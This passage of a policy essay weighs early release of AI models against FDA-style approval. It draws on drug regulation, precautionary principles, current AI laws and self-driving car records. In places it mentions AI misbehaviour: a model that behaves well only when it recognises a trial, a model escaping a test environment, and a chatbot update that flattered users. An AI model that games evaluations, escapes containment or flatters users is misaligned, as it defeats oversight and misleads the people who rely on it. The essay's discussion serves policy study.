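Critics replied that drug discovery had slowed in other countries too, although later comparisons with Britain suggest that regulation explains part of the American decline. They also objected that counting new drugs treats a minor variation on an old pill as equal to a cure. The FDA also applied the 1962 standard to drugs it had approved earlier, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Peltzman's method relied on doctors and patients to discover through use which drugs didn't work and stop buying them, which is difficult when so many illnesses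 get better on their own. His critics were right to doubt the size of his estimate, but delay clearly does some harm.

How much delay is worthwhile depends on how many deaths it prevents and how many it causes. Suppose companies develop 100 drugs. Ten would each kill 1,000 people before anyone noticed, and the other 90 would each save 100 lives a year. A one-year trial that catches all the harmful drugs prevents 10,000 deaths, but 9,000 people die waiting for the good ones. If the trial takes two years, 18,000 people die waiting, and patients would be better off without the trial.

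Officials are likely to worry too much about approving something harmful. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified, whereas people who die waiting for a good one seldom know that it could have saved them. An AI company has the opposite incentive, because it loses revenue while it waits and pays for only part of the harm it causes. Giving the decision to a regulator would therefore replace a bias toward acting too soon with a bias toward waiting too long.

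People with AIDS drew attention to the harm of waiting for drugs to be approved. In October 1988, members of the activist group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Officials later let some patients who couldn't join a trial take drugs still in testing. From 1992, the FDA could also approve a drug for a serious illness based on a substitute measure, such as a count of immune cells, if the maker went on to test whether patients actually did better.

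The activists had a much stronger case for faster approval than an AI company has. They were asking to take a risk themselves, for their own benefit, and many of them would soon have died without treatment. Few people would die because a new chatbot was delayed, and the people asking for a faster release are mostly those who sell it.

Substitute measures can also mislead. The Concorde trial tested the drug AZT in people who had HIV but no symptoms. Those who took it immediately had better cell counts than those who waited, but after three years 92 per cent of them were alive, compared with 94 per cent of the others. AI regulators would face this problem constantly, because a test score is also only a substitute for what they want to know.

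### How much evidence should people need before acting?

Drug approval is one application of the precautionary principle, a family of principles that call for protective action before anyone has proved a serious harm. These principles vary widely in strength. The 1992 Rio Declaration has a weak version, which says that governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Hardly anyone would object to that, but it doesn't specify how much protection is enough.

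A strong version of the precautionary principle forbids an activity that might cause serious harm until the people who want to do it show that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on those who want to carry out the activity.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Keeping a new drug off the market might kill patients, so the principle forbids banning the drug as well as approving it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. They may fear a new technology and ignore the dangers it would replace.

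His objection works well against a general ban on AI systems that might cause bounded harm. A chatbot may persuade one user to stop taking her medicine and another to see a doctor in time. The FDA avoids the paralysis by making companies prove their drugs are worth the risk, not that they are harmless. It also has a clear starting point, because patients can usually continue with existing treatments while it decides.

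Defenders of the strong version usually limit it to catastrophic or irreversible harm. Sunstein himself came to support such a limited principle. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out conditions for applying it. People should avoid the option with the worst possible outcome if they can't assign reliable probabilities, if that outcome is unacceptable, and if they care relatively little about what they could gain beyond what the safer option offers. The outcome must also be realistic, since otherwise people could block any option by imagining a catastrophe it might cause.

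AI probably does not meet all of these conditions. Someone who expects AI to cure her illness cares very much about the additional gains. Both options may also risk catastrophe. For instance, a careful developer's delay could let a reckless one build the first dangerous system. In that case, even the confined principle forbids both options. The principle gives clearer guidance on particular steps that nobody can reverse. A developer that publishes a powerful model for download should need much stronger evidence than one that runs it on its own servers, where a mistake is easier to correct.

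### An FDA for algorithms?

The lawyer Andrew Tutt made an early case for AI approval in "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017). He thought courts would struggle with algorithms because their harms can be spread thinly over many people and are hard to trace to anyone's mistake. He proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by how well people can predict and explain them. Most would face light rules, such as disclosure requirements, but the agency could require approval before sale for the most complex and dangerous ones. The less anyone understands a system, the more evidence its maker would have to produce. That is sensible, but it would put nearly every modern chatbot in the strictest group.

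The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) applies the FDA's methods to foundation models, the large general systems that companies build chatbots and other products on. The British research institute drew mainly on the FDA's rules for high-risk medical devices (Digital Watch, *Ada Lovelace institute publishes new report on applying FDA oversight Lessons*). These rules fit foundation models better than the rules for pills do, because devices often contain software and their makers keep changing them.

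The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, is more cautious about FDA-style review of foundation models. Its *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* finds that such review works best for a particular application, whose safety and effectiveness a regulator can check. Reviewing a general model may be too difficult to be workable. A regulator can test whether software that reads chest scans works, but there is no such test for a model that might be used for anything from writing poems to planning a drug schedule.

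Reviewing only the applications of AI models would leave serious gaps. OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT flatter users and ChatGPT's failures in conversations about suicide both involved a general-purpose chatbot. A model that breaks out of a company's test environment can harm people before it has any application. A regulator could combine the two approaches by checking general models for a short list of severe dangers and medical or legal products for whether they work.

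Two other findings by AI Now support some form of approval. *What does the FDA do* points out that under enforcement after the fact, poorly funded agencies must prove wrongdoing, often long after the harm, whereas review before sale makes the manufacturer prove its case. *Lessons from the FDA model* adds that policymakers have concentrated on AI's risks and paid too little attention to whether AI systems work. The benefits to users are supposed to justify much of the risk of early release, so if no one has measured those benefits, no one knows how much harm they justify.

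*Certified Safe* proposes a regime based mainly on aircraft certification, which would start long before a model is sold. A developer that planned to use more than a set amount of computing power would need permission before training a model. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would specify the conditions under which the developer could use it. The regime would therefore cover dangerous models that a company uses only internally, which rules about sales do not.

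*Certified Safe* acknowledges several difficulties. A company might secretly use a model before approval, and a limit based on computing power might not separate dangerous models from safe ones. It is also hard to write a complete list of requirements and design reliable experiments to test them. Aviation shows the risk of a regulator depending on a company's expertise. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and faulty flight-control software then contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

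Opponents doubt that anyone could meet such a standard. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects that people who demand proof of safety seldom explain what a model must be safe from. This is a fair complaint, and supporters can answer it only by naming the outcomes they want to measure. The paper also argues that requiring approval would probably be an unconstitutional restraint on speech, because AI systems produce speech. That objection may be strong against a regulator who judges a model's opinions, but it seems weaker against one who tests whether the model breaks into computers. Finally, the paper argues that people who defend computer networks need powerful models early. Delay could hurt their work, although a regulator could give them early access without approving a general launch.

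### Phases for a product that changes every month

Drug researchers call these outcomes endpoints. A cancer trial might count how many patients are alive after five years, and the researchers have to choose that endpoint before they see the results. The table shows how a regulator might adapt the phases of a drug trial to a new chatbot model. The numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | Equivalent for a chatbot | What it could reveal |
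|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Simulated users and models with planted faults | Dangerous abilities and known types of failure |
| Phase 1 | A few hundred staff and paid volunteers, with limited tools | Frequent failures on real tasks |
| Phase 2 | Several thousand consenting adults, with people checking suspicious conversations | Faults that affect about one user in 1,000 |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred thousand volunteers, half of whom keep the old model | Whether the new model does more harm than the old one |
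| Phase 4 | General release, with public incident reports and a power of recall | Rare faults and effects on society |

A chatbot has no single purpose, so it would need several endpoints. The regulator could require a new model to do no worse than the old one in areas such as conversations about suicide or advice about medicines. It could set an absolute limit on abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. It would also have to measure the benefit to users. If the developer of GPT-4o had been required to choose such endpoints in advance, it could not have treated the popularity of its flattering update as evidence of safety, because user ratings and safety would have been separate endpoints.

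Some endpoints would require very large trials. Suppose the old model mishandles one in 1,000 conversations about suicide and a new model mishandles two. Researchers would need about 23,500 such conversations with each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users have such a conversation in a given week, so a one-week trial would need nearly 16 million users in each group. Simulated conversations would be cheaper and safer, but like cell counts in HIV trials, they are a substitute for measuring what happens to real people.

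Common failures are much easier to study. A chatbot company can collect thousands of conversations in an hour, while a drug trial may take years because the disease takes years to progress. A regulator would need to set the length of each trial phase by how long the harm takes to appear. Flattery would show up within days, but emotional dependence might take half a year. The regulator wouldn't have to copy the FDA's timetable, under which a company could spend more than six years on trials of a model that rivals would overtake in months.

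The FDA also lets makers of medical devices that use AI submit a plan for future changes, including the tests each change must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. An AI regulator could do the same for routine updates and require a new trial when a model gains a new ability or access to new tools.

It would have to define "routine" carefully. OpenAI's flattering update combined several small changes, each of which looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. A plan that exempted small changes from testing would have missed the problem. Requiring the complete model to pass the same tests after every update might have caught it.

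No endpoint can fully solve Yudkowsky's problem. An approval regime depends on evidence from trials. Unlike a drug, a model could recognise that it is in a trial, and one that behaved well only while people were watching would produce excellent evidence. For such a model, a regulator could demand other evidence, such as an examination of its internal workings, or refuse approval until reliable methods exist. The regulator would then be relying on the confined precautionary principle rather than on trial results.

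### Altman's change of position

Sam Altman once supported something close to an FDA for AI, in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). His proposed agency would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, and independent experts would audit them. Gary Marcus, a scientist who testified beside him, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before any widespread deployment.

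Altman defended iterative deployment at the same hearing. He saw no conflict between this and licensing, since he also said that a system had to meet a safety standard before release. A drug company similarly has to learn from real people and satisfy a regulator before it sells to everyone.

Two years later, Altman sounded very different. On 8 May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be for America to create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process" for AI, and he answered that it "would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Cruz's wording invited that answer, and when Senator Brian Schatz asked whether companies regulating themselves was enough, Altman said no and added that some policy was good. But he had become more afraid that regulation would go too far. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow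 down’ U.S*, noticed that he hardly mentioned safety, which he had brought up dozens of times in 2023.

By June 2026, Sam Altman was urging lawmakers not to require even ordinary government approval before a launch, according to people familiar with his message (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). He wanted them instead to give the Commerce Department more money and more scientists to test AI models. Under that plan, officials could discover that a model was dangerous but could not stop its release.

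Altman may have changed his mind about licensing for good reasons, and competition with China was a central theme of the 2025 hearing. But his original argument has become stronger. In 2023 he told senators that licensing was meant for future models far more powerful than those of the time, and those models are now much closer. OpenAI also has more to lose from a delay than it had then, so there is good reason to judge his arguments on their merits and give little weight to his authority.

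### Current law

China already requires something close to approval for public chatbots. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its model with the Cyberspace Administration before launch. Neither the European Union nor the United States has a law that gives a regulator the FDA's power over general-purpose models, but companies there still face some restrictions.

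The European Union relies on duties and penalties. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They don't need permission to release a model, but the European Commission can demand information, order them to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most of the Act's stricter rules for high-risk uses have yet to take effect, and even under these, many developers will be allowed to assess their own systems. Articles 60 and 61 already require a company that tests a high-risk system on people before selling it to obtain their consent.

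Three American states rely mainly on publicity. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days, and protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours for incident reports. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

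| Rules | Permission before release? | Main duties | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | Yes | Trials, evidence of safety and benefit, monitoring | Refuse approval, halt trials |
| China's rules for public chatbots | Yes, in practice | Security assessment, registration | Refuse registration |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general models | No | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports | Fine the developer, order withdrawal |
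| California SB 53 | No | Published safety plan, incident reports | Seek fines |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Published safety plan, faster incident reports | Seek fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Annual outside audit from 2028 | Seek fines |

These state laws should help people learn from failures, since they require companies to report incidents they might otherwise have kept quiet about. They are less effective at limiting harm. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its safety plan can find a broken promise, but a company that promised very little may pass easily. The laws also don't shift the burden of proof to the company. It may release its model unless somebody shows that it has broken a rule, whereas a drug company must show that its product deserves approval before selling it.

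Under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, federal agencies were to design a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), bases the choice of models on their ability to attack computer systems, so it offers little protection against a chatbot that harms its users in conversation. It also states that nothing in the section on the framework authorises a mandatory licence. A month later, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's departing AI adviser, repeated that there would be no formal licensing,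 according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

The government has acted more like a licensing authority than the order suggests. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the administration's request. Altman reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

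Such informal approval can limit harm, but it lacks much of what makes the FDA's decisions trustworthy. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the secret standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It recommends independent assessors and public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Commerce Department's AI centre is supposed to be independent, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. Some secrecy about methods of attack is reasonable, but people outside the government can't tell whether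 officials have stopped a dangerous model, favoured a company or missed something.

Congress is considering whether to require approval by law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Three further proposals came in early December, none of which would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before every release. Under the other two, a developer could release a model unless the regulator intervened, so the public would depend on officials noticing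 the danger in time.

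## What did testing self-driving cars on public roads show?

American regulators have already had to choose between approving self-driving cars in advance and letting companies learn by testing them on public roads. A company doesn't generally need federal approval to put a self-driving car on the road, and in the 2010s some states, notably Arizona, let companies test with almost no conditions. Supporters argued that imperfect cars would improve through use and save lives in the long run. That is close to the argument for releasing AI early, and self-driving cars have now travelled enough miles to test it.

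### The case against waiting

Kalra and Groves's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a study for the research institute RAND, compares three rules for selling self-driving cars. Companies could sell the cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, or only once they were 75 or 90 per cent safer.

If people drive the same amount either way, the lives saved in a year are roughly

*D* × *s* × *r*.

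The number of lives self-driving cars save depends on how many people would die if humans did all the driving, what share of miles the self-driving cars travel, and how much safer they are. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If self-driving cars had covered a tenth of the miles and been 10 per cent safer, they would have saved about 370 of those people. A strict rule makes self-driving cars safer but keeps them off the road until they qualify, so they save no lives before then.

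*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) documents the full model, which also allows for changes in how much people drive, how fast ordinary cars improve, and whether older self-driving cars can be upgraded. Users supply their own assumptions about these factors, and the model calculates how many people would die. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios that the researchers examined.

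| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% better) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until they cover 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in the short term in most of them. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband ran a self-driving vehicle company at the time and said he had no influence on the work.

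Faster learning explains only part of the gap between the two scenarios. Early release produces nearly perfect cars five years sooner, but it also lets buyers start switching to self-driving cars 20 years sooner. The cars are also safer than the average driver from the first day, so early release does not increase total deaths even at the start. By contrast, people who want to release AI early usually accept extra harm now in return for safety later.

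RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggested that cars slightly worse than human drivers might still save lives overall if developers used early deployment to improve them quickly. The gamble looks good because human drivers already kill so many people. Suppose the early cars are 10 per cent more dangerous than human drivers and cover 1 per cent of US miles for three years. At the 2016 death rate, they would cause about 111 extra deaths. Cars 90 per cent safer than human drivers would save 333 lives a year over the same miles, so the early release breaks even if it makes the safer cars available four months sooner.

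Kalra and Groves identified two ways their conclusion could be wrong. A crash might provoke a backlash that halted the whole industry, so Kalra thought the cars should probably be released when they were somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect. Waiting would also lead to few or no additional deaths if the cars could improve rapidly without widespread use, but *The Enemy of Good* called that implausible.

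### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was 49 and was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The agency found that the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the label changed, it ignored her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. It also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. It determined that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left.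 Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and then not to brake hard at all if braking could no longer prevent the crash.

That design relied on the human operator to take over, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and thought an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It also listed as factors Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's crossing the road with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

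Uber already knew about most of these dangers. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for such pedestrians. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it rarely checked the cameras inside its cars. It still cut the crew in each car from two operators to one in autumn 2017, which let it run more cars.

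Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB's chairman said the company "did not make safety the top priority" (quoted in Engadget, *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality*, 2019).

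Six months after the crash, Uber had software that would have started to brake more than four seconds before the impact, according to the company's own simulation. It solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own radars. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it used two operators, a camera that sounded an alert when the driver looked away, and a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 miles an hour. The death changed Uber's priorities more than it added to what the company knew, since Uber could have made nearly all of these improvements before anyone died.

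### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. After it stopped, its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

A human driver caused the first collision, and even a careful driver might not have avoided the second. The dragging was a new kind of failure, with a valuable lesson for every company in the business: a car should stay where it is if a person may be underneath it. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software.

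But Cruise was slow to share that lesson. Its staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, yet its early statements to the press and its first report to the federal road safety regulator didn't mention it. Staff who met officials tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and didn't describe what it showed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. A law firm Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and found no deliberate plan to deceive them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and a month later General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

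The backlash that Kalra feared came, but it ended only one company's service. Competitors kept operating, partly because California could suspend one company's permits without stopping the others.

### Tesla's customers as testers

Tesla asked its customers to supervise its unfinished software. In October 2020 it gave a small group of owners a test version of a system it called Full Self-Driving, and by the end of 2022 any North American owner who had paid for the system could use it. Tesla warned drivers that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". This warning was frank, but it informed only drivers, not other people on the road.

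Supervising an automated system that is usually right is hard. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, notes that monotony wears down people's attention and that many drivers trust such systems too much. Uber's operator had three weeks of training and still watched television on the job. Tesla's customers had no comparable training, and no supervisor reviewed how they monitored their cars.

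Federal investigators reported in 2024 that foreseeable misuse of Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, appeared to have contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes. In Florida in 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction while its driver was reaching for his phone, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car. In 2025 a jury held Tesla one-third responsible.

The records of Tesla and Waymo count against the idea that the company with the most miles learns the fastest. Tesla's customers had driven billions of miles with its software, but when the company opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it still put employees in the cars to supervise them. Waymo had begun carrying the public in Phoenix without a driver in 2020. The comparison is imperfect because Waymo's cars use laser sensors and detailed maps, while Tesla's rely mainly on cameras.

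### Waymo's slower expansion

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened a driverless service to the public 11 years later, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024.

Before removing the trained operators from its cars, Waymo found a way to learn from accidents they prevented. Whenever an operator took control, engineers could simulate what the car would have done otherwise. Including these simulations, Waymo's cars in Phoenix had 47 collisions or minor contacts in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020, of which 29 were only simulated. None of the 47 was likely to cause a severe injury.

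By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares how many crashes they had with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Both counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone died or had a serious injury | 58 | 3 | 95% |
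| Anyone reported an injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A pedestrian had an injury | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| A cyclist had an injury | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Waymo takes its crash rates for human drivers from police reports and weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported. It can't adjust for the time of day, and its cities get little snow.

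Waymo chose the method, so independent results matter. The IIHS researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have called the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate, though the sample was small.

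Empty cars may also lower the injury figures, because they have nobody inside to get hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. This probably explains little of the gap, because airbag crashes fell by just as much.

Waymo has not yet driven far enough for a reliable comparison with human drivers on deaths alone. At the national rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have only about three deaths over the same distance.

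Waymo came close to meeting the condition that *The Enemy of Good* called implausible. It passed the 75 per cent standard for injury crashes with a small fleet that it owned and maintained itself, in a country where people drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. The IIHS figure for Waymo's first 50 million miles is almost the same as Waymo's own figure for 271 million, so there is little sign that it needed widespread use to become this safe. It did need real roads, where it learned with trained drivers before it carried the public without them.

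Kalra and Groves were still right that delay causes harm. Now that these cars are much safer than human drivers, holding them back would mean more injuries. That is a reason to spread a technology that has already proved safe, but it doesn't show that releasing a dangerous one is the best way to make it safe.

### Which precautions worked

Trained drivers can make public testing much safer, but only if the company checks that they are paying attention. Waymo's operators took control in time to prevent many possible collisions, which then occurred only in simulations. Uber filmed its operators but seldom watched the recordings.

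Testing in a small area limits how many people a fault can harm and lets engineers learn one set of streets well. It doesn't make a careless test safe, since Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg on a fixed 11-mile loop. It also produces less data, which left Waymo's early result in Austin uncertain.

California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report crashes since 2014, and the federal government has done so since 2021. Neither rule makes comparison easy, because companies have to report crashes but not how many driverless miles they cover, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage. The IIHS researchers judged that 50 of Cruise's crashes were serious enough for a police report, but they couldn't say whether that was many or few. Crash counts alone can also be misleading. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that the company's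 crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

The power to suspend a permit gives companies a reason to be careful and honest, but officials often use it after the harm has happened. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death, when Uber had already stopped. The state had never asked Uber for a plan to keep its operators alert. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require one, and have experts review it, before allowing any test. California was able to act against Cruise before anyone died, but it depended on the company to disclose what had happened.

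### Pedestrians who never agreed

Nobody asked Herzberg whether she would take part in Uber's test, but nobody asks pedestrians whether they accept the danger from human drivers either. A self-driving car that replaces a more dangerous human driver lowers the risk to pedestrians, so they have little reason to object to the change. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. That is a strong argument for the change, and much stronger than a promise that pedestrians will benefit later from what a company learns now.

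The comparison depends on which human driver the car replaces. Goodall (2021) points out that average crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that merely matches the average is safer than a drunk driver but more dangerous than a sober one. If drunk drivers cause 30 per cent of deaths on 2 per cent of the miles, sober drivers are about 29 per cent safer than average, and a car that is only 10 per cent safer than average is about a quarter more dangerous than a sober driver. RAND's lowest standard could therefore leave a pedestrian worse off on a street where most drivers are sober. Waymo's cars easily exceed the 29 per cent improvement needed to match the sober drivers in this example.

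Total harm can also fall while some groups are hurt more. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, argue that a self-driving car must reduce overall risk without moving risk onto vulnerable groups or driving in ways that would count as negligent in a person. A fleet that protected its passengers but hit more pedestrians would fail this standard even if fewer people died. Waymo's record doesn't show risk moving onto pedestrians, since its injury crashes with them fell by even more than its injury crashes overall. Uber's test did badly on both vulnerable groups and negligence. It exposed pedestrians to software that couldn't anticipate an ordinary way of crossing the road, and switching off the Volvo's own braking would have been careless in any driver.

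### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI companies often release agents much as Tesla released its software, by asking customers to supervise a system that is right often enough to make supervision tedious. If they followed Waymo's approach, they would rely more on trained staff, start with a narrow range of tasks, and publish failure rates that outsiders can check. These precautions could make AI releases safer, but the results still wouldn't be as easy to interpret as Waymo's.

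Crashes are easy to count because they leave damage and often a police report, though the IIHS researchers still had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and judge the severity of 736 crashes. Bad advice from a chatbot, like GPT-4o's flattery, may do harm that nobody traces or records.

Human drivers also provide a baseline. The IIHS could compare Waymo with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places over the same period. The baseline is much less clear for a chatbot that a lonely teenager uses at night. Without it, he might have called a friend or talked to nobody. For an agent that can do things no person could do, there may be no human record to use for comparison.

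Self-driving cars also keep doing the same job as they improve. A better car crashes less often, and its weight and speed limit the damage when it does. One software fault can affect a whole fleet, as it did at Cruise, but the company can take the fleet off the road. A more capable AI agent can take on larger tasks and break into better-defended systems, so its failures may do more total harm even as they become rarer. If a new model fails a tenth as often as the old one but each failure does 100 times the damage, the expected harm is ten times as great. Yudkowsky also worries that capable AI systems may behave well only because engineers are watching, which nobody needs to worry about with a car.

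## Does avoiding a catastrophe justify accepting smaller disasters?

Making failures rarer doesn't always make people safer, because they may trust a more reliable system with more power, and its eventual failure may then do more damage. Some philosophers go much further and argue that making AI safer could be a mistake, or that an AI disaster may be the best chance of getting governments to stop before a later system kills everyone. Both claims are much stronger than the usual case for early release.

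### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for some chalk to improve her grip. You shouldn't give it to her, because it won't stop her falling but will help her climb higher, where a fall may kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

They argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk, and set out four premises:

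1. AI will certainly suffer a safety failure at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect an act to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. In a footnote, the three philosophers define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, more than three times the number killed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. No known AI incident has killed close to that many people. The philosophers present the argument as a puzzle, and challenge anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to decide which premise to give up.

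The third premise has some support. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred note that training models on human feedback, which developers use to align them, has arguably been crucial to making them useful enough to sell. But a safety measure can encourage risk without cancelling out its benefit. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people in safer cars drove more dangerously, so safety rules saved no lives overall. Later researchers mostly found that any such effect was much too small to cancel out the benefit of seat belts.

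### Could safety keep up with power?

Optimists reject the first premise. Cappelen and colleagues reply that making disasters less frequent only postpones the next one until AI is more powerful. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, and they see three obstacles to this. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety takes precision, whereas almost any use of great power can do damage. And even if safety kept pace with danger on average, danger would sometimes exceed it, and the later this happened, the worse the results would be.

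These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they don't make failure certain. If the chance of a disaster stays at 1 per cent a year, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one within a century. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every five years, the chance that a disaster ever happens is only about 7 per cent, even though the risk never reaches zero. The bullseye comparison also assumes that doing damage takes no skill. Crashing a car takes none, but a system that tried to take control from humanity would have to succeed at many difficult tasks while people tried to stop it.

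The three philosophers could answer that a 7 per cent chance of killing everyone is still much worse, on average, than certainly killing 10,000 people. That is true, but it is a reason to accept the smaller disaster only if it would prevent the larger one.

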